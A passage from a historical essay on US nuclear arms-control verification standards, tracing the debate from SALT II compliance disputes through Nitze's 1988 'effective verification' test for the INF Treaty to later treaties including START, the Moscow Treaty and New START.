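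The United States had never ratified SALT II, so the administration called Soviet obligations under it a political commitment. On 27 May 1986, Reagan announced that the United States would no longer observe the SALT limits, and gave the pattern of Soviet violations as his main reason. The country exceeded them on 28 November by deploying its 131st heavy bomber equipped with cruise missiles. Reagan promised that, unless the threat changed significantly, the United States would not deploy more strategic missiles and bombers, or more missile warheads, than the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union kept the SS-25, and the START Treaty later limited it and set the rules for tracking its launchers.

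Reagan's decision was the clearest attempt to answer Iklé's question with action, but it did little harm to the Soviet Union. Halsted thought it helped Moscow, because without the SALT II ceilings the Soviet Union could openly build as many SS-25s as it could afford. Meanwhile, Democratic majorities in Congress were trying to use the defence budget to hold American forces to the old limits, the kind of domestic resistance Iklé had expected.

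### Coded missile-test data

SALT II barred encrypting telemetry only when it impeded verification, so a side that encrypted telemetry from its tests could claim it was hiding only data the other side did not need. As Lowenthal explained, a complaint led to discussion and negotiation in the Standing Consultative Commission. This joint body handled disputes under the SALT agreements but did not weigh evidence and give verdicts.

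American intelligence could easily tell that the Soviet Union was encrypting its missiles' signals. The Soviets had encrypted some signals in the 1970s, and by 1983 they were encrypting nearly everything their new missiles transmitted. Lowenthal noted in 1982 that American officials still denied that encryption had impeded verification. A few years later the administration was certain that it had, and Reagan wrote in Directive 260 that "almost total encryption" had hampered American efforts to verify key provisions.

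Moscow replied that its practices were legal and asked which signals the United States needed. American officials would not say, because a list would have revealed to Soviet engineers what American receivers could pick up and how analysts used it. Both positions were reasonable, but they left the commission with nothing to negotiate. The two governments did not settle the matter until START, which banned encryption of missile-test data in nearly all cases and required each side to hand over recordings of its tests, so that neither had to decide whether a particular signal was necessary.

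This charge best supported Rostow's concern about ambiguity. The United States calculated throw-weight largely from telemetry, so encrypting it also made it harder to prove that a missile had broken the 5 per cent rule. A treaty negotiated under the SALT-era standard had left the United States dependent on data the Soviet Union could withhold while claiming to comply.

### Should small breaches count?

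Critics of adequate verification believed that a state that cheats in small ways will go on to cheat in large ones. Krass quotes one who warned against tolerating "non-adherence in small things lest we lose our credibility". Ranger cites a leaked memorandum to Reagan in which Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger wrote, "From small German violations, great battleships grew."

The German violations were large, however. By Ranger's own figures, the *Bismarck* and its sister ship were each 20 per cent over the limit, and two earlier battlecruisers exceeded theirs by 320 per cent. Violations that large would have counted as significant under the SALT-era standard too, so the example supports responding to large violations rather than looking for minor ones.

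Defenders of that standard also doubted that small breaches revealed much about Soviet intentions. Gerard Smith, who had negotiated SALT I, thought the violations Reagan alleged had no substantial military significance. Halsted considered the Soviet record quite good, with the Krasnoyarsk radar as the one major exception, and blamed most other disputes on vague treaty language. He quoted an American general who told the Senate in 1985 that the Soviets "have complied with the large majority of the treaties". This evidence suggests that Soviet leaders, whether or not they were honest, paid attention to wording and to what they stood to gain. If so, clearer rules would do more good than treating every breach as a sign of worse to come.

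Critics also argued that tolerating violations weakens a treaty. If one side keeps every provision and the other keeps only those it likes, the treaty restrains only the first. Reagan wrote in Directive 260 that the United States would not allow a "double standard of compliance". The danger is real, and saying nothing about the Krasnoyarsk radar would probably have encouraged Moscow to finish it.

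But accusations can also weaken a treaty. Halsted said that the commission had resolved most disputes to both sides' satisfaction until Weinberger ordered the American commissioner to use it only to make accusations. Krass added that monitoring for ever smaller breaches raises the number of false alarms. He thought it inconsistent to read treaties as strictly as contracts while presuming the other party guilty.

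False alarms also make it harder to respond to real violations. The administration accused the Soviet Union of involvement in the use of toxins, known as "yellow rain", in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, but many scientists and allied governments did not accept the evidence. Roberts writes that the episode led many of America's friends to doubt that the United States could get its evidence right. Iklé himself had said that a democracy can act on a violation only if the public sees the evidence as authoritative and impartial.

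The critics' most serious objection was that governments recognise a breach as significant too late. Perry had warned in 1977 that a democracy would fail to act on small, gradual and ambiguous signs, because it would hesitate to begin a major arms build-up on doubtful evidence. Wallop added that officials could always call a breach insignificant when they did not want to face it. He recalled a CIA briefing in 1980 about Soviet crews practising how to reload missile silos. When asked what it would mean if the Soviet Union could fire two or three times as many of its largest missiles, the official replied that nobody would be able to fire anything after a first nuclear exchange. Further questioning revealed that his agency had not worked out what it would take to prevent the reloading.

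Krass replied that the significance of a violation is still the right thing to argue about. In his view, people disagreed about verification largely because they disagreed about nuclear strategy. Those who believed a secure ability to retaliate was enough could tolerate considerable cheating, while those who believed even a modest lead in weapons gave a state political power could tolerate very little. He thought calling verification "effective" would not settle that disagreement, and he considered the change of word little more than a semantic and symbolic device. His argument about the word is persuasive, but it doesn't address the problem of Wallop's official, who judged a breach insignificant before doing the analysis.

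A better remedy is to plan the response before a breach, and Ranger found precedents for this. In the 1930s Congress authorised new battleships that the president could order only if another naval power began building its own, and Roosevelt used the authority. In 1963 Senator Henry Jackson made the Senate Armed Services Committee's support for the Limited Test Ban Treaty conditional on a programme of safeguards, with yearly reports on how the administration was carrying it out. Both made a response more likely without requiring anyone to detect smaller violations, so supporters of either standard could have adopted them.

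### The charge that the standard was meant to prevent agreements

A government that does not want an agreement can ask for verification it knows the other side will refuse. Krass thought both superpowers had done this for decades, and that it was never clear how much of the American concern about verification was genuine and how much was "a convenient device" for avoiding limits. According to Smith, Nixon told his SALT I negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed a ban on multiple warheads. Smith believed Nixon must have known the demand was unlikely to succeed.

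Krass saw signs of the same tactic under Reagan. The administration said that it could not verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons, but one analysis found that many officials who made this argument opposed such a ban in principle. In 1984 Vice-President George Bush presented a draft treaty on chemical weapons that would have required states to open all military and government-controlled facilities to international inspectors at short notice. Moscow quickly and predictably condemned it. The United States probably did not want such inspections at home either. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, had remarked that the aircraft maker Lockheed would not much like Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

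The administration answered that Soviet behaviour had made the demands necessary. Reagan wrote in Directive 260 that if the two countries were to make cuts as deep as those he had discussed with Gorbachev, "effective verification is indispensable and cheating is simply not acceptable." This is a reasonable argument for high standards, but it does not show that every official who used it wanted an agreement. Krass himself accepted that most of the disputes involved real worries about verification, and that outsiders had trouble telling these from the excuses.

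After Gorbachev agreed to inspections and, in July 1987, accepted a worldwide ban on intermediate-range missiles, the administration scaled back its demands on 24 August. Dewey reports that it agreed to limit short-notice inspections to a small number of declared sites, rather than all relevant facilities, and withdrew its demand for continuous monitoring of places where missiles were made, repaired and stored. The final treaty still included permanent monitoring at a missile plant on each side.

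The retreat gives Krass some support, since the administration found it could manage with less inspection than it had called necessary. But an administration that wanted only to block agreements would have kept its demands. Reagan signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, and his officials then had to convince the Senate that it met the standard they had accused SALT II of failing.

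## Nitze's 1988 test and the INF Treaty

Much of that task fell to Paul Nitze. He had helped negotiate SALT I, and in the late 1970s he became one of the best-known critics of SALT II, which he argued was too weak. He made that case through the Committee on the Present Danger, the group whose position Charles Kupperman argued in the 1979 newspaper debate. Nitze led the American delegation when talks on intermediate-range missiles began in 1981, and by 1988 he was special adviser on arms control to the president and the secretary of state. He now had to say how much undetected cheating he would accept under another treaty.

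### The three conditions

Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, records the definition of effective verification that Nitze gave at the Senate hearings. Verification was effective if the United States could detect any Soviet move beyond the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", and could do so "in time to respond effectively" and so deny Moscow "the benefit of the violation". Nitze had used similar words in a speech on 15 December 1987, a week after the signing, and said that this was what Reagan had in mind when he called for effective verification. The text of the speech is among the papers kept with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988).

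Under the first condition, verification could miss a small breach and still be effective. A single missile forgotten in a warehouse, for example, would break the treaty without giving Moscow a usable force. Nitze did not say how many missiles would be significant. The number was probably lower than it had been under SALT II, because after a complete ban the United States would have no counterpart to even a modest hidden force. A hundred SS-20s, with three warheads each, would have given the Soviet Union 300 warheads in a class where the United States had none.

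Whether a violation is detected in time depends partly on how long the response takes. Replacing the American missiles would have been slow. NATO decided in December 1979 to put new missiles in Europe, and the first deliveries came in November 1983, according to Staples (1988) in *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"*. The treaty also required six months' notice of withdrawal. A quick response would have had to come from other weapons, and Nitze pointed out that NATO would still have about 4,000 nuclear warheads in Europe, some of them able to reach deep into the Soviet Union.

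Denying the Soviet Union the benefit of a violation means cancelling its gain, which Iklé had thought too little to deter anyone. But hiding missiles is also expensive. If it costs C whether or not anyone finds them, and the cheat faces no penalty beyond the lost gain, the earlier formula for the value of cheating becomes:

(1 − dr)G − C

If there is an even chance that the United States will both detect the breach and respond, cheating is no longer worthwhile once its cost exceeds half of the possible gain. Nitze defended the treaty largely by arguing that the cost would be high and that the gain would shrink as the hidden missiles aged.

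Nitze's definition also assumes that the United States can respond and will choose to, which Iklé had doubted. Five former defence secretaries, among them Harold Brown and Caspar Weinberger, endorsed the INF Treaty in early February 1988. According to a news agency report in the CIA file, witnesses that week also agreed that past Soviet cheating called for a specific American plan of response, which Nitze's definition did not require.

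### How the treaty was supposed to meet the test

The checks began with a declaration in which each side listed its missiles, launchers and support equipment, and their locations, as of 1 November 1987. Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, gives totals of 1,836 Soviet missiles and 859 American ones. The lists came with site diagrams and photographs, and each side had to update its list when the treaty took effect and every six months after that. Soviet negotiators at first refused to provide a picture of the SS-20 outside its canister, but they sent one on the morning of the signing.

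The location rules depended on the lists. As the State Department explained in its analysis for the Senate, printed with the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988), an intermediate-range missile awaiting destruction had to be in a declared deployment area, at a declared support facility or in transit. Having one anywhere else was a violation. A transit could last up to 25 days, like a relocation under START, and the owner had to report it within 48 hours of its end.

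Inspectors then checked the lists against what they found at the sites. According to Harahan's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, American teams of ten had 60 days from 1 July 1988 to visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. Inspectors also watched the missiles being destroyed and went back to confirm that each site had closed. Either side could dispose of up to 100 missiles by launching them. The treaty banned coded signals from these launches so that neither side could test a new missile while claiming to dispose of an old one.

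After these baseline visits, each side could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year, a limit that fell in stages to ten. Inspectors flew to an agreed entry point and only then named the site they wanted to see. The host had nine hours to get them there and, starting one hour after they named the site, could not remove any banned item from it. This made it risky to bring missiles back to their old bases, which had the shelters and equipment to support them.

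But short-notice inspectors could go only to sites on the agreed list. In his December speech, Nitze said that only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles. Civilian Pentagon officials had wanted such inspections, but intelligence and military officials objected to giving Soviet inspectors the same access in the United States. The administration dropped the idea when it scaled back its demands in August 1987.

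That November, less than a month before the summit, the United States briefly revived the idea. Colonel Robert Linhard of the National Security Council staff proposed that each side keep a secret list of places it would never open. Soviet inspectors could visit a factory that made Froot Loops breakfast cereal, to use his example, but the United States could turn them away from an intelligence site. American negotiators feared that Moscow would put too many places on its list. The chief Soviet negotiator rejected the plan, and Washington did not pursue it.

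The Votkinsk factory was a special problem because workers there had assembled the banned SS-20 and were still assembling the permitted SS-25, which had a similar first stage. Without a check at the gate, the Soviet Union could have shipped SS-20s out as SS-25s. The treaty let up to 30 American inspectors live at the plant for as long as 13 years. They could look inside eight missile canisters a year, whereas Soviet negotiators had at first offered to let them look inside every thirtieth canister. Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a missile plant in Magna, Utah.

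American engineers planned to weigh and measure each vehicle leaving Votkinsk and to X-ray any that could hold a banned missile. The Soviet authorities needed to read the data to make sure it wasn't being used for espionage, while the Americans needed to know that nobody had altered it. Sandia National Laboratories, a government weapons laboratory, proposed sending the readings unencrypted, followed by a short code calculated from the whole message with a secret key. If anyone changed the readings, they would no longer match the code.

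The United States still had to monitor the SS-25 bases by satellite, since inspectors could not enter them under this treaty. During the three years of elimination, it could ask the Soviet Union up to six times a year to open the garage roofs at an SS-25 base, and then check by satellite for SS-20s inside.

The total ban made verification easier. A photograph of a single SS-20 would be enough to prove a violation, whereas under a limit of 100 missiles the United States would also have to count the others. In 1983, when Moscow was still refusing a ban, American negotiators had suggested equal ceilings of between 50 and 450 warheads. Any of those ceilings would have required the United States to count mobile missiles across the whole Soviet Union. The ban also covered production and flight tests, so any test of an intermediate-range missile was a violation once the early disposal launches had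 ended. The two sides would not have to argue about a 5 per cent difference in throw-weight, as they had over the SS-25.

The negotiators also left out warheads, which they could not easily verify. Richter notes that the treaty had no provisions for counting or dismantling them, and a missile's owner could remove the warhead and guidance system before destroying the missile. Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican who led the opposition, complained that the treaty would not destroy a single warhead. Nitze's colleagues had chosen limits they could check, as the SALT negotiators had when they counted launchers because satellites could see them.

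### Hidden missiles

*INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reports Nitze's testimony to the Foreign Relations Committee on 28 January 1988. Nitze said that neither the treaty nor any verification system could guarantee that the Soviet Union would hide no missiles in its vast territory, but that a significant secret force would come "only at great cost and risk, and with steadily decreasing reliability". He had explained in December that this was because Soviet forces could not test the missiles, train troops to operate them or maintain bases for them without being seen.

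This is a good argument about a force that has been hidden for ten years. It is weaker for the first year or two, because the SS-20 was a proven missile, in service since 1977, and one moved from its base to a warehouse would probably still have worked the following spring. Nitze partly allowed for this when he said that Soviet commanders would doubt the missiles "especially over time". For the early years, his case depended more on the difficulty of secretly training crews and maintaining equipment, and on the warheads NATO would still have.

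Halsted thought the Soviet Union had almost no reason to hide SS-20s because the permitted SS-25 could hit the same targets. Some opponents used the same fact against the treaty, asking what good it did to ban one missile if another could replace it. Nitze replied that using expensive long-range missiles against European targets was generally "a waste of assets". All three points can be true if the SS-25 was a legal but more expensive substitute. The ban would then have made it more expensive for Moscow to threaten those targets, and hiding SS-20s would have added little to what it could do legally.

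### The dispute over the SS-20 count

The Soviet Union declared 650 SS-20s, and American agencies disagreed about whether to believe it. A February 1988 newspaper report, also in the CIA file, says the CIA and the State Department had estimated between 550 and 600 a year earlier, and raised their figure to 700 after the Soviet declaration. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) estimated between 1,000 and 1,200. A draft of the main joint intelligence assessment for 1988 used 950, which was the basis for Helms's charge that Moscow could be concealing 300 missiles.

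Much of the gap came from an assumption about spare missiles. The Pentagon had long held that each SS-20 launcher had at least one missile for reloading. It therefore counted 800 to 900 missiles in the field and added 200 to 300 in storage, for roughly the DIA's total. The Soviet Union eventually destroyed 509 SS-20 launchers, according to Hafemeister. With one reload each, they would have had 1,018 missiles, but the Soviet Union declared 650, or about 1.3 per launcher. The agencies could count launchers with some confidence but had to infer how many missiles were in storage.

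The Los Angeles Times article *Secret Paper Fuels Debate on Arms Pact* reports that Helms produced a top-secret document at the first hearing to support his accusations. Senators then called William Webster, the CIA director, to testify in private. Time quoted Helms as saying, "The Soviets have a plan to cheat and are cheating." He later suggested that someone had "cooked" the books. The February newspaper report, citing unnamed sources, said that Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had pressed the DIA's director to lower his estimate, and that he had refused because he had seen no new intelligence to justify it. Nitze told the senators that the estimates varied but that the Soviet data was "on the whole" within their range.

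If the DIA was right, the Soviet Union had between 350 and 550 undeclared SS-20s, able to carry at least 1,050 warheads. Senators could not determine from Nitze's definition whether that would be acceptable. His argument about declining reliability applies to 550 missiles as well as to five, so by itself it is not enough to establish how many would be significant. But a larger force would be harder to hide because it would need more crews, vehicles and storage sites.

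The same newspaper mentioned intelligence assessments that the United States had only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting an illegally deployed SS-20. Under a total ban, however, the Americans needed to find only one. If the Soviet Union deployed ten missiles at separate places and each had an independent 20 per cent chance of being found, the chance that all ten would escape detection was 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Like the Milburn and Watman calculation, this one depends on independence. Ten missiles hidden in the same forest might be found or missed together, in which case the chance that all ten would escape was 80 per cent. The estimate also concerned deployed missiles. Missiles stored in a warehouse would have been harder to find, though less useful.

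The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 in late May 1988, and it took effect on 1 June. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2012), Reagan's Moscow summit with Gorbachev forced senators to finish. The margin shows that Helms had failed to persuade his colleagues, but they had reasons besides verification to vote yes. Henry Kissinger, for instance, reportedly thought the treaty badly flawed but favoured approval because rejection would undermine America's NATO allies.

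By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 654 SS-20s, four more than it had declared. This confirmed that the declared missiles were gone, but it couldn't show that there had been no others.

### "Trust, but verify"

Reagan summed up the treaty's verification for the public with a rhyming Russian proverb, *doveryai, no proveryai*. He learned it from Suzanne Massie, an American writer on Russian culture who advised him informally. The World (2014) reports her account that she taught him the phrase over lunch just before he left for his October 1986 summit with Gorbachev in Reykjavik. She told him that Russians liked to talk in proverbs and, according to WNYC's *Suzanne Massie taught President Ronald Reagan this important Russian phrase*, that as an actor he could learn this one. A White House memorandum by Kuhn (1986), in *Lunch with Suzanne Massie*, shows that the two planned to have lunch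 on 6 June that year. This may have been a different lunch, or Massie may have remembered the lunch as closer to the summit than it was.

Massie had asked Dmitri Shagin, a young dissident in Leningrad, about Russian proverbs. Shagin recognised this one when he watched Reagan on television. "My words came out of his mouth," he said in the Los Angeles Times article *President Is a Proverb-ial Storyteller With Russians*.

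The best-known use of the proverb came at the signing ceremony on 8 December 1987 (Reagan 1987, *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*). When Reagan recited it, Gorbachev answered, "You repeat that at every meeting." Reagan said he liked it, and went on to describe the treaty's verification as the most stringent in history. The phrase helped him politically by reassuring conservatives who distrusted the agreement.

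The proverb does not set a standard, because it leaves open how large a violation the United States must be able to detect and how soon. Warnke and Kupperman could both have used it to support their opposing views of SALT II. In 1988 Secretary of State George Shultz stated the administration's position more exactly when he told the Senate that there was no such thing as "absolute, 100 percent verification". Officials still needed Nitze's definition to say how much verification was enough.

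### How different was it from "adequate"?

The table sets the SALT-era standard, as Warnke's agency explained it in 1978, beside Nitze's.

| | Adequate verification (1978) | Effective verification (Nitze, 1988) |
|---|---|---|
| Violations that matter | Those large enough to alter the strategic balance | Those that exceed the limits "in any militarily significant way" |
| Confidence of detecting them | High | High, "not perfect" |
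| Timing | Early enough for the United States to respond | "In time to respond effectively" |
| Aim of the response | To offset the threat | To deny the violator "the benefit of the violation" |
| Small violations | Some may escape notice without changing the balance | Not mentioned |
| Means available under the treaty it defended | Satellites and other national technical means, with a simple shared database | National technical means, detailed data exchanges, inspections and monitors at Votkinsk |

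The differences are slight in every row but the last. The Congressional Research Service finds that the two standards "seemed to be quite similar" in practice, particularly when officials testified for a treaty. The Reagan administration had said that the United States must also be able to detect and respond to minor violations. Nitze's definition omits this requirement, which James Baker partly restored in 1992.

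Nitze's reasoning also resembled that of the officials he had opposed in the 1970s. Cyrus Vance had thought that relying on an untested weapon would be too risky for Moscow. Nitze said much the same about a hidden SS-20, although he was referring to missiles deteriorating in storage and Vance to a new design. Brown and Weinberger had defended different standards, but both supported the treaty, which fits this reading. Weinberger now told Helms that nobody claimed perfect verification.

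Gottemoeller (2007) argues in *Looking Back* that the treaty nevertheless achieved a breakthrough by allowing inspectors into sensitive missile facilities in both countries for the first time. Harahan reports that members of the two alliances carried out only five on-site inspections in 1987 under a European agreement on military exercises, while the two superpowers had the right to carry out more than 340 in the INF Treaty's first full year.

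Halsted thought the administration had oversold inspection. In his view, Reagan's attacks on earlier treaties had persuaded the public that inspection was essential, so Reagan needed it to make this treaty look better. Halsted expected the United States to rely on satellites and other technical means much as it had before. He had a point about undeclared sites, where the United States depended on the kinds of intelligence it had used to monitor SALT. But inspectors could confirm what was at the declared sites instead of leaving analysts to estimate it. They also made it risky for the Soviet Union to cheat at its existing bases or its main SS-20 factory. A government that has to find new crews, bases and workshops for cheating faces a higher cost (C in the formula above) and gives satellites more to detect.

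The research service is right about the definitions, because the Reagan administration asked the Senate to accept roughly the level of risk that Carter's officials had called adequate. Gottemoeller is right about the treaty, because the administration gave senators better evidence that the risk was no higher. Inspection supplied only part of that evidence. Nitze also credited the treaty's clear wording and its restrictions on missiles and bases. Eugene Rostow had wanted improvements of this kind when he said that treaties should produce fewer ambiguous situations.

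The same definition could require more inspection under a different treaty. Nitze said in December 1987 that START would need inspections of suspect sites and wider monitoring of factories, because it would limit missiles instead of banning them. Carlucci told senators that START would have to let Americans visit any suspected missile site, a right the administration had just given up in the INF Treaty.

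## How later administrations changed or set aside the test

By the time START reached the Senate in 1992, the Soviet Union no longer existed. American officials kept using the phrase "effective verification" for the next two decades but changed what it required.

### Baker's addition

Secretary of State James Baker defended START at the 1992 hearings. As Hafemeister records, he repeated Nitze's definition, which covered only militarily significant breaches. He added that the United States should also be able to detect "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk to its security.

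Baker's version restored part of the Reagan administration's original demand that Nitze had left out, the ability to detect minor breaches. The Congressional Research Service explains that Reagan's officials thought the United States would be harmed politically if Moscow seemed to violate treaties at will, even when it gained nothing militarily. Baker's version was milder than the original demand because it required the United States to detect patterns of breaches, not each one, and set no deadline for a response.

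Even so, spotting a pattern takes good monitoring. Suppose a state commits ten small breaches and the other side has an independent one-in-five chance of noticing each. The other side then has about an 89 per cent chance of noticing at least one, but only a 32 per cent chance of noticing three or more, and fewer than three would hardly make a pattern. If the chance of noticing each rises to one in two, the chance of noticing at least three rises to about 95 per cent.

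START probably did not meet this test in every respect. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* (1992) lists matters on which American intelligence had less than high confidence, among them mobile missiles in storage and the number of warheads some missiles actually carried. The committee thought that ten warhead inspections a year would show over time whether Russia was adding warheads to its missiles in silos, which is the kind of detection Baker had in mind. But the director of central intelligence could "neither confirm nor refute" the Soviet figures for stored mobile missiles. American negotiators had wanted permanent monitors at the plants that made the rocket motors, but they dropped the demand in return for concessions on American bombers.

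The administration still called the treaty as a whole "effectively verifiable". A major reason, according to the committee, was that officials did not think Russia had the ability or motive to cheat. When senators asked how many hidden missiles would be militarily significant, the Joint Chiefs of Staff declined to give a number and said Russia had little military incentive to cheat. The committee would have preferred that they name a number before intelligence analysts published their cheating scenarios. The order matters because a threshold chosen afterwards can always be set just above the amount of cheating the analysts admit they might miss.

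The committee acknowledged that its confidence depended on politics, writing that the same gaps in monitoring would have caused much more concern if the Soviet Union had still been united and aggressive. By 1992 the case for effective verification relied quite heavily on Russian intentions, whereas in 1978 Warnke's agency had assured senators that it did not rely on Soviet intentions.

### The Moscow Treaty

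The George W. Bush administration took this reasoning further. The Moscow Treaty of May 2002 contained no verification measures. In July, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld (2002) explained why in *Moving Towards a Post-Arms Control Relationship*. His prepared text called for him to hold up START, which was 700 pages long and had taken nine years to negotiate, and then the new treaty, which was three pages long. He said the difference showed how much more the two countries now trusted each other.

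He gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee three reasons for leaving verification out. He said there was not "any way on earth to verify what Russia is doing with all those warheads". He thought verification was also unnecessary, because the treaty recorded reductions that each side had already decided to make, so neither had an interest in evading it. Finally, he did not want to create a new forum for bitter debates about compliance.

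The first reason is too sweeping. It was largely true of warheads in storage, but the treaty limited deployed warheads. American inspectors were already checking some of those under START, and a clearer definition of which warheads counted would have let them check more.

Rumsfeld's second reason mattered most. He said the United States no longer sized its forces to match Russia's and would have made its cuts whatever Russia did. If so, a Russian violation would not have required an American response, so Nitze's test hardly applied. Baker's addition would still have applied, since a pattern of small breaches might have shown that Russian intentions were changing. But detecting such a pattern would have led to the arguments about compliance that Rumsfeld hoped to avoid.

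He allowed for the possibility that he was wrong about Russia. He told the senators that Russia had working warhead production lines, while the United States would probably need most of a decade to restart production. The administration therefore planned to store some of the warheads it removed, partly in case relations changed. In Nitze's terms, the administration had kept its ability to respond but given up new ways to detect violations.

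Officials also pointed out that START's inspections would continue, but START was due to expire in December 2009, three years before 31 December 2012, the only day on which the Moscow Treaty's limit applied. Unless the two governments extended START's measures, its inspections would end before Russia could break the limit. The Senate seems to have noticed this gap, as it required yearly reports on the status of that extension and on efforts to improve verification, according to a summary published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. The U.S. Senate (2003) then approved the Moscow Treaty by 95 votes to none. New START replaced it before the limit took effect.

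### The ban on producing fissile material

In July 2004 the same administration announced that another treaty, the proposed fissile material cutoff treaty, could not be verified. The treaty would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Bush Shifts Fissile Material Ban Policy*, the United States had been urging negotiations on it since 1995 at the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member body in Geneva. Ambassador Jackie Sanders told the conference that an American review had raised serious concerns that "realistic, effective verification" was "not achievable". She said the United States still wanted the ban, but without verification.

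The administration objected to both the cost of inspection and its likely results. *The Fissban* (du Preez, 2005) quotes the administration's view that effective verification would need inspections extensive enough to compromise "key signatories' core national security interests" and too expensive for many countries. According to the news report *U.S. Shifts Stance on Nuclear Treaty*, the State Department added that even extensive measures would not give it high confidence. In a later statement, also published by the Acronym Institute, American diplomats said that the conference could finish the treaty far faster if it left out verification.

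The technical worry was reasonable, because plants that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a few kilograms of plutonium are enough for one weapon. The amount of undetected production that would be significant depends on who is cheating. Material for five bombs would barely affect a country with thousands of warheads but would transform the position of a country with none, so verifying a worldwide treaty would require detecting amounts that small.

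The cutoff treaty faced a higher standard than START had. In 1992 officials had less than high confidence about several of START's limits and still called the treaty effectively verifiable. Officials could defend the difference by saying that START had many limits, so strong monitoring of some made up for weak monitoring of others, while the cutoff treaty would have had only one main obligation.

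In both 2002 and 2004, the administration held that a treaty could be worth signing without verification, and said that good verification was out of reach. But in 2002 it had also said that verification was unnecessary because Russia was becoming a friend and had no reason to cheat. In 2004 it could not say that about every state that might join a worldwide ban.

The two are better reconciled by how little the United States would have given up by complying with either treaty, even if others cheated. The Moscow Treaty allowed it to keep the force it had already planned, and the cutoff treaty would have banned production that it had already stopped. The Arms Control Association called the policy "trust, but don't verify". Having little to lose is a coherent reason to accept an unverified treaty, but it does not meet Nitze's test, and it ignores the danger that governments might rely on a ban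 that others were secretly breaking.

The Obama administration reversed the decision in 2009 by accepting a negotiating mandate that required effective verification. In *FMCT Verification* (2009), Christopher Ford, a former Bush administration official, complained that the Obama administration had not explained why the earlier finding was wrong.

### New START

START expired on 5 December 2009, and Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START the following April. They had promised "effective verification measures" drawn from the experience of START. One critic of the treaty was Paula DeSutter, Bush's assistant secretary of state for verification from 2002 to 2009. In her Heritage Foundation talk *Verification and the New START Treaty*, DeSutter (2010) accepted that no verification is perfect and asked whether this treaty's was good enough.

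Her definition of "effective" was broader than Nitze's. It included how well the United States could detect a breach, how the other side had behaved under earlier treaties, how dangerous cheating would be, how hard it would be to respond, and what restrictions the treaty placed on the United States. She concluded that New START was not effectively verifiable by this measure.

The table shows the main differences between the two treaties, as the Congressional Research Service describes them.

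| | START (1991) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Missile-test data | Open signals and shared recordings for nearly all tests | Shared data from up to five launches a year on each side |
| Factories for mobile missiles | Permanent monitors at the gate | No monitors, but 48 hours' notice before a missile leaves |
| Exercises by mobile missiles | Notice of each exercise, with a right to inspect afterwards | Neither |
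| Serial numbers | Mobile missiles | All long-range missiles and heavy bombers under the treaty |
| Main inspection quotas | 15 a year for declared data and suspect sites, and 10 for warheads | 18 a year, with 10 at bases for deployed weapons |

Russia had resisted sharing any test data, arguing that the exchange would be unequal because it was developing new missiles while the United States was only occasionally testing old ones. Secretary of Defense Robert Gates said the United States did not need the data to verify the treaty. START had limited throw-weight and used flight tests to decide how many warheads each type of missile counted as carrying, but New START did neither. DeSutter replied that the United States still had to know how many warheads a new missile could carry, and that Russia would choose which tests to share.

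Gates was right about checking compliance, but DeSutter had a point about breakout. A country that puts two warheads on a missile with room for six stays within the limits until it adds the other four. Nitze's test requires time to respond, and a country that doesn't know about the spare room may overestimate how much time it has. DeSutter's account of the Bush years also shows that this was not simply a dispute between parties. She had fought to keep all of START's rules on test data, apart from an exemption for missile-defence tests, while the Pentagon had wanted to keep none of them.

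Other critics worried about losing the monitors at Votkinsk, because the United States would no longer have its own count of new mobile missiles. American officials answered that they had 15 years of records, and that Russia was adding only six or seven missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s. This reply is strong, because even if Russia had secretly doubled that rate, it would have taken ten years to hide 60 to 70 missiles. But with four warheads each, those missiles would have carried roughly a sixth of the 1,550 warheads the treaty allowed, so the United States could not ignore production altogether.

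The administration relied partly on serial numbers to track missiles after they left the factory. DeSutter called this "verification by paint" because the inspected side applied the numbers and satellites could not read them. She asked how anyone would know if Russia changed a number or used it twice. Inspectors could still compare the numbers with the shared database, as they had under START.

DeSutter pointed out that New START allowed fewer inspections than START. The administration answered that it had inspected 73 facilities under START and would have only 27 to inspect under New START, so each would receive almost twice as many visits. The quotas support this, since START's 25 inspections a year came to about one visit per site every three years, and New START's 18 came to two. Under New START, inspectors could also check data and count warheads on the same trip. The higher rate made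 cheating at declared bases riskier, but it did not help detect cheating elsewhere, where DeSutter thought inspectors' rights had weakened.

She also doubted the value of the warhead counts. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton had said that the United States would, for the first time, monitor the actual number of warheads on deployed missiles. DeSutter asked what inspectors would learn from finding six warheads on a missile they had thought carried two, since the treaty set no limit for any single missile and the discovery would reveal nothing about the others. Her objection is too pessimistic if Russia has declared a figure for each missile, because one wrong figure casts doubt on the rest. If one declaration in ten were false, ten random checks would have about a 65 per cent chance of exposing at least one false declaration.

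She was alarmed that New START permitted concealment at missile bases, but START, the treaty she preferred, had contained the same exemption in nearly identical words.

The administration generally answered that a treaty with fewer limits needs fewer checks. New START dropped the limits on throw-weight and on spare mobile missiles, so the United States no longer had to verify them. DeSutter accepted this reasoning but counted it against the treaty. She predicted very few Russian violations because so little would count as one. Much of her criticism was therefore about the limits themselves, as Kupperman's had been in 1979. But it also bears on verification, because Baker had added the detection of patterns of marginal violations to the test. A government can find such a pattern only if the treaty has detailed rules to violate, so each rule the negotiators removed took away a possible early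 warning.

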